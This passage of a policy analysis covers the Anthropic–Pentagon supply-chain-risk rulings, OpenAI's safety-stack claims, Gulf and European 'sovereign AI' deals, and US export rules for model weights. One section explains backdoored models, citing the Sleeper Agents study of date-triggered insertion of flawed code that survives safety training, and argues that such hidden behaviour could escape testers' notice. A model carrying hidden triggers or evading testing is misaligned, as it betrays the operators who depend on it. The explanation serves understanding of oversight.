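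The government produced no evidence against this account. By the time of the ruling, it had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door, and the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. The declarations come from Anthropic, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and would have been well placed to contradict them.

Anthropic also had few ways to learn how the military used Claude, because it could not see the prompts. One was to ask a contractor, as an Anthropic executive did about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the one on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic said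 there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

### Behaviour built in before delivery

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It also ordered both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates.

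Anthropic had strong evidence that it couldn't reach a deployed copy of its model, but before delivery a developer has more influence than anyone else over how its model will behave. The government came to rely on this point, arguing in California that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy views, whatever the contract allowed.

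Developers can train a model to behave differently when its prompt contains a particular trigger, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, especially from the largest models. The fingerprints that developers use to trace copies rely on a similar technique.

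An air gap doesn't prevent this kind of interference. The developer needs no connection to the model if the trigger is something the model will read anyway, such as a date or the name of a country.

Testing before approval helps, but some hidden behaviour is much harder to find. Testers would quickly notice a model that openly refused to plan air strikes, but they might never notice one that gave slightly worse advice about a particular kind of operation, or that changed only after a trigger they hadn't thought to try. The Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon's record contained no discussion of its ability to test each model and no explanation of why testing would be inadequate.

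The larger weakness in the government's argument is that it applies to every developer. If unpredictability were enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon couldn't use OpenAI's or Google's models either. The government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the May appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao used the same phrase, and Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

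To single out Anthropic, the government had to argue that it couldn't trust the company, but the government's own conduct made that hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

### What the two courts decided

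The California case concerned a law that defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the company didn't fit the definition, that the government had punished it for criticising the Pentagon in public, and that it should have had a chance to respond beforehand. She also faulted the Pentagon for not recording what less drastic measures it had considered. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

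In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The court's opinion begins by tracing the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions.

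Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of the ruling. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Judge Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

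Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In other words, the Pentagon could keep an old copy that Anthropic can't access or shut off, but it would soon want a newer one, whose behaviour Anthropic would have shaped.

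The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than take the less drastic option of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly, as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She wrote that Congress had not meant the law to reach "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat.

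The majority was right that the Pentagon depends on Anthropic for new versions, but it would depend on any developer in the same way, because each trains its own. Anthropic differed from its competitors in openly refusing to permit two uses. Henderson's reading accounts better for that refusal, because a developer that planned to sabotage a model in secret would have had every reason to sign the contract.

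The two rulings don't formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Anthropic has therefore defeated one designation but remains subject to the other.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

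Outside groups mostly reacted according to the side they had already taken. The trade association CCIA, which had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, called the decision troubling. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But Anthropic had reserved only contractual control. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, it would have faced a legal dispute while Claude kept running. A commander might still reasonably worry that the dispute would end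 the supply of new versions.

### How OpenAI says it can enforce its limits

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow use for all lawful purposes, but claimed to have better means of enforcing limits than Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

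OpenAI gave three reasons why these limits would hold. It would provide the models only through the cloud and not install them on devices such as drones. It would run its own "safety stack", including classifiers it could update. And its staff with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI said these measures together would let it check independently that nobody crossed its red lines. Anthropic had none of these powers over Claude Gov, according to its declarations.

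Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published and the Northern District of California quotes. He also said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". Amodei runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his accusations are weak evidence by themselves, but there are good reasons to doubt each measure.

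Keeping the model in the cloud stops someone from installing it inside a drone, but the model could still choose a target from a data centre and send the coordinates to a weapon by radio.

A classifier works from text, and the same text can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find links among 10,000 people in a commercial dataset. The prompt may not show whether those people are Americans, how the Pentagon got the data, or what the Pentagon will do with the answer. Similarly, a list of recommended targets looks the same whether an officer will study each one or a machine will fire at them all.

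OpenAI's cleared staff can ask about the context, but the Pentagon decides which projects they may see. If staff found a violation, secrecy law would prevent them from describing it in public. OpenAI could complain to the Pentagon, stop work or sue.

OpenAI could answer that a safeguard can be useful without catching every breach. Mass surveillance requires a huge number of similar requests, and classifiers and logs are much better at detecting such a pattern than a single misuse. Officials who know that the supplier's staff may read the logs also have a reason to stay within the limits. The case for OpenAI's approach is therefore stronger for surveillance than for weapons.

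The contract permits use for all lawful purposes, so if OpenAI's classifier blocked a use that the Pentagon's lawyers considered lawful, OpenAI would have to show that the agreement allowed it to do so. OpenAI has published extracts from the contract, but they don't show who would win such a dispute or whether the classifiers have ever blocked a classified request.

### Why enforcement is also a power to interfere

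OpenAI's ability to block forbidden requests also lets it block permitted ones, by mistake or on purpose. A classifier that mislabels a medical evacuation plan as an attack plan could delay help for the wounded. By its own description, OpenAI has more technical ability to deny the military a working model than Anthropic had, yet the Pentagon excluded Anthropic.

The Pentagon's choice is easier to understand if its main concern was who decides which uses are acceptable. OpenAI accepted that the law sets the outer limit on use, so the Pentagon could regard OpenAI's filters as part of a service it had agreed to buy. Anthropic insisted on two limits of its own. Anthropic could not enforce them on a deployed copy, but Michael expected it to try through updates.

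A developer with no technical control over a delivered model can honestly promise not to interfere, but it must then rely on the customer to follow its usage policy in good faith. To enforce the policy, the developer must be able to see prompts, block requests or stop the model, and a customer at war will fear all three.

Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 shows how hard it is to compromise. He said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael described this as an "approval role" in military operations. The federal district court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy.

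Some designs make interference harder while keeping part of the enforcement. A filter could flag suspicious requests for review without blocking them. Claude Gov's monitor could work this way if someone independent, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, read its risk scores. The developer would learn nothing about individual operations, and the filter couldn't stop them. But a reviewer who works for the customer may overlook abuses that the customer's leaders want, and a review after the event comes too late to prevent a wrongful air strike.

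The customer can also protect itself against updates. It can keep the previous version installed until the new one passes its tests, and switch back if the new one behaves oddly. It can also run the same tasks on a competitor's model and investigate when the answers differ. These precautions would expose crude interference quickly and make subtle interference riskier for the developer. A customer that keeps an old version can also go on using it indefinitely, so a developer that objects to the customer's conduct can only refuse to supply the next model and wait for the old one to become obsolete.

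## Sovereign deals in the Gulf and allied states

A foreign government that buys an American model has to worry about both the developer and the US authorities who can give the developer orders. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave such governments one reason to want a local copy. Many governments now ask for "sovereign AI", and sellers use that label for very different deals.

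### Four meanings of "sovereign"

*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, collects some definitions of sovereignty. Honduras invoked "national ownership" when it launched its platform. The UK's AI minister spoke of the state having enough leverage to secure access to the technology. In February, delegates from more than 100 countries called for "complete independence" from foreign platforms. The Trump administration defines sovereignty as "owning and using best in class technology", which in practice means buying American technology.

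Four narrower meanings of "sovereign" are easier to check. The first is local data, meaning that prompts, answers and records stay in the country. A supplier can store transcripts locally and still run the model abroad, so a buyer has to ask about processing as well as storage.

Local hardware means the servers are in the country, although a foreign company may own and control them. A local operator is a domestic organisation that runs the serving software and decides what to log and when to update.

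In the most demanding sense, a sovereign deal gives the country a local copy of the model that keeps working if the supplier withdraws. This requires weights it can decrypt without the supplier, and enough chips and skilled staff to run them. A sealed server in a ministry keeps data and hardware in the country, but it stops working if the supplier stops renewing its keys.

It also matters whether a frontier model's weights are in the country. Even a large data centre may not hold them, because its owner could use it to train other models, run open-weight ones or rent machines to foreign companies.

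### Stargate UAE and G42

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full size, it could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

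The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. The partners announced that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

None of it was reported to be running by late October 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected that year.

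Stargate UAE would give the country local hardware run by American operators. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. He is describing access, which doesn't confirm where the weights will be. OpenAI would have little reason to operate a cluster this large without putting its own models on it, but no public source confirms that it has. If it does, its weights will be in a building owned by a company that the UAE's security chief controls.

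OpenAI also signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November, on matters from government permits to investment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). A ministry can use ChatGPT to process permits without anyone moving the model weights to the UAE.

In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) adds that the UAE also accepted the removal of Huawei equipment and pledged about $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects over a decade.

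In November 2025 the US approved exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Fudan's account doesn't make clear whether that limit applied to each company or to both combined. In July 2026 the US moved the UAE into A:5, a favoured export category made up mostly of close allies. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, but may have to change its ownership to keep that right. G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, which would put the UAE's national AI company under American control.

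### Microsoft's data centres in the UAE

The best-documented case of leading closed models reaching the Gulf is Microsoft's. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed an agreement on security and responsible use, with the support of the US and UAE governments.

The following month, Smith told Reuters that a later phase of the partnership could involve moving model weights to the UAE. Reuters noted that weights could not yet be encrypted while in use, and Smith thought that promising ways of doing so were at least a year away. As an alternative, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate, restricted-access part of the data centre for the chips and weights.

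In November 2025 Smith wrote that Microsoft had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of NVIDIA's older A100s, and US licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. He said Microsoft was using its chips there to provide its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers. This is strong evidence that some of OpenAI's weights were in the country, though Smith didn't say which versions. It is weaker evidence that Claude's weights were there, because Anthropic itself runs Claude for Microsoft's cloud customers and could answer their requests from outside the UAE.

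Microsoft also planned to process prompts to its Copilot assistant inside the UAE for eligible organisations from early 2026, and to add 200 megawatts of capacity with Khazna, a data-centre company linked to G42. These customers get local data and hardware, but Microsoft runs the service and could switch it off.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025. The state oil company Aramco holds 49 percent of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. All the data centres in the kingdom had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

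Humain's next steps are much smaller. In October, it announced up to 84 megawatts of new NVIDIA capacity, or about 27,000 GPUs, with the first deployments due by the end of 2026 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). In November, it signed loans for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts, or roughly 8,000 GPUs at the same ratio. A larger loan pays for grid connections that could eventually serve one gigawatt.

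Humain will rent part of this capacity to foreign companies. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed US customer would take 50 of the 84 megawatts. The cloud company Nebius is the first customer at Humain's planned campus in Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Neither deal necessarily gives Saudi organisations a model.

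Humain does have models it can run itself. It develops an Arabic model called ALLaM, and in August 2025 it began serving OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from Saudi Arabia with the chip company Groq. These meet all four tests, because Humain can keep the files and run them without the developer's help.

In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre and a plan to offer Grok, xAI's closed model, throughout Saudi Arabia. They didn't explain whether Humain would receive Grok's weights or only provide the building and power while xAI ran the model. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that AWS was also due to open a Saudi cloud region in 2026. AWS could then host closed models in the country on infrastructure it controls.

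Saudi Arabia lacks the UAE's A:5 status. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Fortune that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's.

Qatar signed its own chip deal on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), which uses SI to mean "super intelligence", says the US will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A third are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar run by US companies. The deal restricts physical and remote access and requires operators to check who their customers are. US officials will monitor compliance. The announcement doesn't mention models, so it doesn't indicate whose weights might end up in Qatar.

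A week earlier, the US had tightened the rules for data centres worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places new restrictions on chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Operators have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries where US officials see a higher risk of diversion, none of them in the Gulf: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-based companies that file reports are exempt from this requirement.

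These conditions limit how sovereign a data centre can be. Fudan's article criticises an earlier draft rule, which the US withdrew in March 2026, because it could have let American officials inspect foreign data centres and their logs. It warns that such a site could become a US "enclave" on another country's soil. The Qatar deal may raise the same problem, depending on how the monitoring works. The published conditions concern chips. Controls on entry to the building will also help protect any weights inside, but an operator could account for every chip and still lose a copy of a model.

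### The attacks on Gulf data centres

In March 2026, Iran retaliated for US and Israeli air strikes with missile and drone attacks on Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to CNAS, they disabled two of the three data centres in AWS's UAE region and caused severe outages in banking, payments and business services. AWS services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September.

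Stargate UAE could be attacked next. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also been attacked.

The UAE is now revising its plans, according to six of Reuters' sources. Four of them expect a network of data centres across the country to replace the single campus. Officials are considering underground sites and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The redesign may also include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. The first phase is expected to continue with some changes. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

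Destroying a server harms the customers who depend on that site but not the developer's model, because the developer has other copies. A government that insisted on a single local copy, with no backup abroad, could lose its model when it most needed it. CNAS makes a similar point about data, noting that the UAE's residency rules limited the use of AWS's cross-border backups after the strikes. It argues that sovereignty should mean continuity in a crisis and recommends strict local hosting only for the most sensitive work.

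That advice is sound for a fire or a missile, but it doesn't help a government that fears its supplier. If an American company holds the backup, the same US order could cut off both copies. Estonia avoids this problem for its government records by backing them up in a "data embassy" it controls in Luxembourg. A country could do the same with a model it is licensed to hold, if the licence allows a second site and that site has enough chips to run the model.

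An attack could also make theft easier. Guards may evacuate, alarms and cameras may fail, and repair crews may enter in a hurry. Someone could take a disk from a wrecked rack, and its owner might assume the blast destroyed it. Reports of the March attacks mention no thefts, and disk encryption would protect the weights unless the thief also got the key. But a developer with models in a war zone needs a way to revoke a site's keys immediately and account for every disk afterwards.

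If the campus were spread over many sites, one missile could no longer shut it all down, but each extra site would give a thief another target. Sites inside mountains could help with both problems, since they are hard to bomb and have few entrances.

### Allied states and the German and French approaches

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and it expected partners to invest in Stargate's wider network. Stargate UAE was the programme's first big infrastructure project. Other agreements are much more limited. Greece's September 2025 agreement, for example, covers support for start-ups and the use of ChatGPT in schools, which are ordinary customers.

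In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public-sector workers that they planned to launch in 2026. It would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that operates Microsoft's Azure technology in German data centres. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI.

A German company would therefore run OpenAI's models on German soil, which satisfies the first three tests. The fourth is doubtful because the service needs two American suppliers. If Microsoft withdrew, Delos might continue for a while without security updates. If OpenAI withdrew, the outcome would depend on who held the keys and whether the licence let Delos keep using the last version, neither of which the announcement covered.

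France has avoided this dependence by using a French developer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral for models and software that will run on French infrastructure, with the ministry's own AI agency in charge. Mistral has long sold models for customers to run themselves, so the ministry can probably get a copy it can run without the company. Washington also can't order Mistral to withdraw it, though the servers still need American chips. The disadvantage is that the strongest models come from American developers.

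A smaller country might combine foreign technology with a local operator, as Honduras did. According to CNAS, the California company MeetKai set up the country's AI platform through Hondutel, the state telecoms company, which gave MeetKai regulatory standing and access to the government. The deal is poor evidence that a leading developer would hand over its best weights in the same way, because MeetKai isn't one.

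The table applies the tests to the main deals.

| Deal | Local data | Local hardware | Local operator | Works if the supplier withdraws | Frontier weights confirmed in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Possible | Under construction | No; OpenAI and Oracle | No sign of it | No |
| Microsoft in the UAE | For some services | Yes, Microsoft's | No | No | Probably, for OpenAI's models |
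| Humain with ALLaM and gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; these are not frontier models |
| Humain with Grok | Possible | Planned | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Qatar's chip deal | Unclear | Planned | For a third of the chips | No model announced | No |
| OpenAI for Germany | Planned | Planned | Planned, SAP's Delos Cloud | Doubtful | No |
| French armed forces and Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No; Mistral's models trail the leaders |

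No deal in the table clearly gives a foreign state a frontier model that it could keep running against the developer's wishes. The deals that give a state real independence use weaker models.

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government wants to make sales like these routine. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department invited the first proposals in April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages with five layers:

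1. Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for fields such as health, education or defence

A package for hospitals might combine American chips in a local data centre, software for labelling scans, a model, security monitoring and a diagnostic tool. The group has to be able to supply every layer, but a buyer doesn't have to take them all.

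Under the programme, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American, though officials can make exceptions. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. An American company can also build a package around a foreign open-weight model by providing the installation, security and support, but not if the model's developer is from China or another "country of concern". Companies from friendly states can sometimes supply the main hardware or the model in packages for their home country, so Mistral could in principle provide the model in a package for France.

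In return, the government promotes the packages abroad, gives priority to related export licence applications and refers companies to sources of federal finance. It doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale.

The call for proposals doesn't require the foreign buyer to receive the weights. Applicants only have to explain who will build, own, operate and support the system. A package could be a subscription, a copy of the weights on the buyer's own machines, or something in between, so a government can't tell from the "full stack" label which of the four kinds of sovereignty it would get.

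The programme attracted 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the work. By mid-November the Commerce Department had selected its first 33 packages. It planned to accept proposals for specific foreign opportunities from 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). A group formed for a single deal needs to cover only the layers that deal requires.

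It will be hard to tell how many exports the programme causes. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Microsoft was serving models from the UAE before the programme had accepted any proposals, which supports their point. CNAS (2025) advised the US government to focus on "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than American strategy calls for.

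CNAS's later article suggests using the programme to address fears about sovereignty. The government could help pay for confidential computing for health, finance and defence, and favour proposals that include credible local partners. It could also offer American open-weight models to countries that want to run their own copy. A country that chose one would gain independence but have a somewhat less capable model.

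### The case for exporting models

Supporters expect these deals to spread American influence. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that a country that builds hospitals or power grids on American AI also adopts American privacy and security standards, and that the choice becomes nearly impossible to reverse.

That probably overstates how firmly a model ties a customer to its supplier. The Pentagon, for example, moved most of its classified AI work away from Claude within months. Data centres and the software built around them are harder to replace. If the choice were irreversible, a cautious government would have even more reason to demand a copy of the model under its own control.

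The deals have displaced some Chinese suppliers. The UAE, for example, committed to removing Huawei equipment. Their effect on which models countries use is less clear. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, which they had built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that Aramco had installed DeepSeek's model in its main data centre. American chips can run Chinese models, so a chip deal alone doesn't determine whose model a country uses.

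Money and computing power are stronger reasons for developers. Gulf states can provide capital, land and energy on a scale that few other partners can match, and much of the planned capacity is for American companies. Revenue is harder to assess because the companies have not published the financial terms of the model deals. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* also lists US jobs and growth as benefits, although building a data centre in Abu Dhabi creates construction jobs there rather than in the United States.

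### The case against, and some replies

The host state is the most capable potential thief of model weights. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said that he and a colleague had passed on information about users who criticised the Saudi government. The case showed that a friendly state was willing to recruit insiders at an American technology company, though it involved personal data rather than weights.

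Defenders of these deals can argue that American companies will operate the most important sites, and that a Gulf state caught stealing a model could lose its supply of chips. The threat is credible, since G42 is considering selling control to keep that supply. But it only deters theft that the developer can detect, and some attacks on confidential computing hardware leave no trace. The host state's agents could also recruit the Americans who operate the sites.

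Diversion means that chips, or the use of them, reach someone the US meant to exclude. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a company called Megaspeed was involved in $12 billion of deals for NVIDIA's chips and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Inspectors can count the chips in a large known campus more easily than they can follow chips sold through resellers. A customer who rents machines through a front company is harder to catch, because the chips never leave the data centre. The November rule addresses this by requiring data centres to investigate who owns their customers, so its success depends on how honestly the data centres do this.

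Even if nobody steals the weights, a government that licenses them could use them for repression. A language model can read and summarise far more private messages than a security service's staff could. In 2019 Reuters reported that former US intelligence operatives had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and journalists, including the human rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor. A licensed model could reduce the number of staff the UAE needs for such surveillance.

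Supporters of the deals can argue that a refusal by American developers might change little, because these governments already have access to good open-weight models. This argument is fair for ordinary text analysis, which doesn't need the latest model, but weaker for tasks where the newest models are much better, such as finding flaws in phone software. If OpenAI operates the service and can see the prompts, it has a chance to detect and stop abuse. A sovereign copy gives the government independence from Washington, but it also removes the developer's chance to detect and stop abuse by that government's security services.

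The deals can also give the host bargaining power over the developer. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds have discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, months after the two announced their data centre. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said its planned venture fund will invest only in companies that do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ staff in the kingdom.

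In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted the company to accept Gulf investment. But he worried that the hope of more money in later rounds would give the investors "soft power" and make it harder to refuse other requests, such as building large data centres in the region.

The dependence is mutual, because the Gulf companies need American chips and models. But the US government controls chip exports, and a developer can't count on it to use that leverage on the developer's behalf. A developer that relies on one host for a large share of its computing power or capital will find it hard to object when that host wants weaker monitoring or its own copy of the weights. The developer can protect itself by keeping enough capacity elsewhere to close the site without cutting off its other customers, and by agreeing in the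 contract, before the servers arrive, who will hold the encryption keys.

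## When sending or sharing weights counts as an export

US export law covers software and technical information as well as goods, so a developer may need a government licence to send weights abroad even if it only transmits a file. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules for items with both civilian and military uses, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR can also apply after an item has left the country, or when someone in the United States sees it.

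### One copy, several kinds of transfer

Suppose a developer in California licenses a model to a shipping company in the Netherlands and sends the weights to the company's data centre in Rotterdam. The engineer who maintains the servers there is an Indian citizen. This one copy can involve several legally different transfers.

| Event | Legal term |
|---|---|
| The developer sends the weights from California to Rotterdam | Export |
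| The Dutch company sends a copy to its office in Turkey | Re-export |
| The Dutch company gives a copy to another company in the Netherlands, or puts the model to a different use | In-country transfer |
| The engineer reads the weights in Rotterdam | Deemed re-export to India |
| The engineer reads the weights during a training course in California | Deemed export to India |

A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A deemed re-export is the same kind of release made outside the United States, though the EAR exempt some of a licensee's regular employees under certain conditions.

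An engineer who replaces a fan in a sealed server learns nothing about the model. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either. But if the engineer is an administrator who can copy readable weights, the developer should assume a release will happen.

The deemed-export rule may not apply to weights at all, because it excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights resemble object code in that people can't read them and computers can run them. Most lawyers who have written about this still treat weights as technology, and no court has ruled on it.

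Since 2016, the EAR have not counted some end-to-end encrypted transfers as exports, as long as nobody deliberately stores the file in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Handing over the key can then require the same permission as handing over the technology. If a developer sends encrypted weights to Rotterdam and releases the key later, it may need a licence for releasing the key rather than for sending the weights. The EAR don't address a key that goes only to an enclave, where by design no person can read the weights, so a cautious developer would treat the whole delivery as an export.

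Many exports need no licence. Whether one is required depends on the item's classification, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of information that might go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, count as a deemed export if a South African receives it in the United States, and be completely off limits to a Russian in Russia.

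The EAR generally don't apply to published technology and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This exclusion usually covers weights that a developer posts online, but it doesn't cover weights licensed privately, because the developer has chosen the recipient and forbidden further distribution.

### The 2025 control on unpublished weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly concerned chips, but it also created the first US export control specifically for model weights. The control applied to certain advanced "closed-weight" models (BIS, 2025), meaning ones whose weights the developer hasn't published.

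The control applied to models that took at least 10^26 computational operations to train, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3. BIS could adjust this threshold, according to the entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The threshold was a proxy for capability, since officials can't easily measure how dangerous a model is before it exists.

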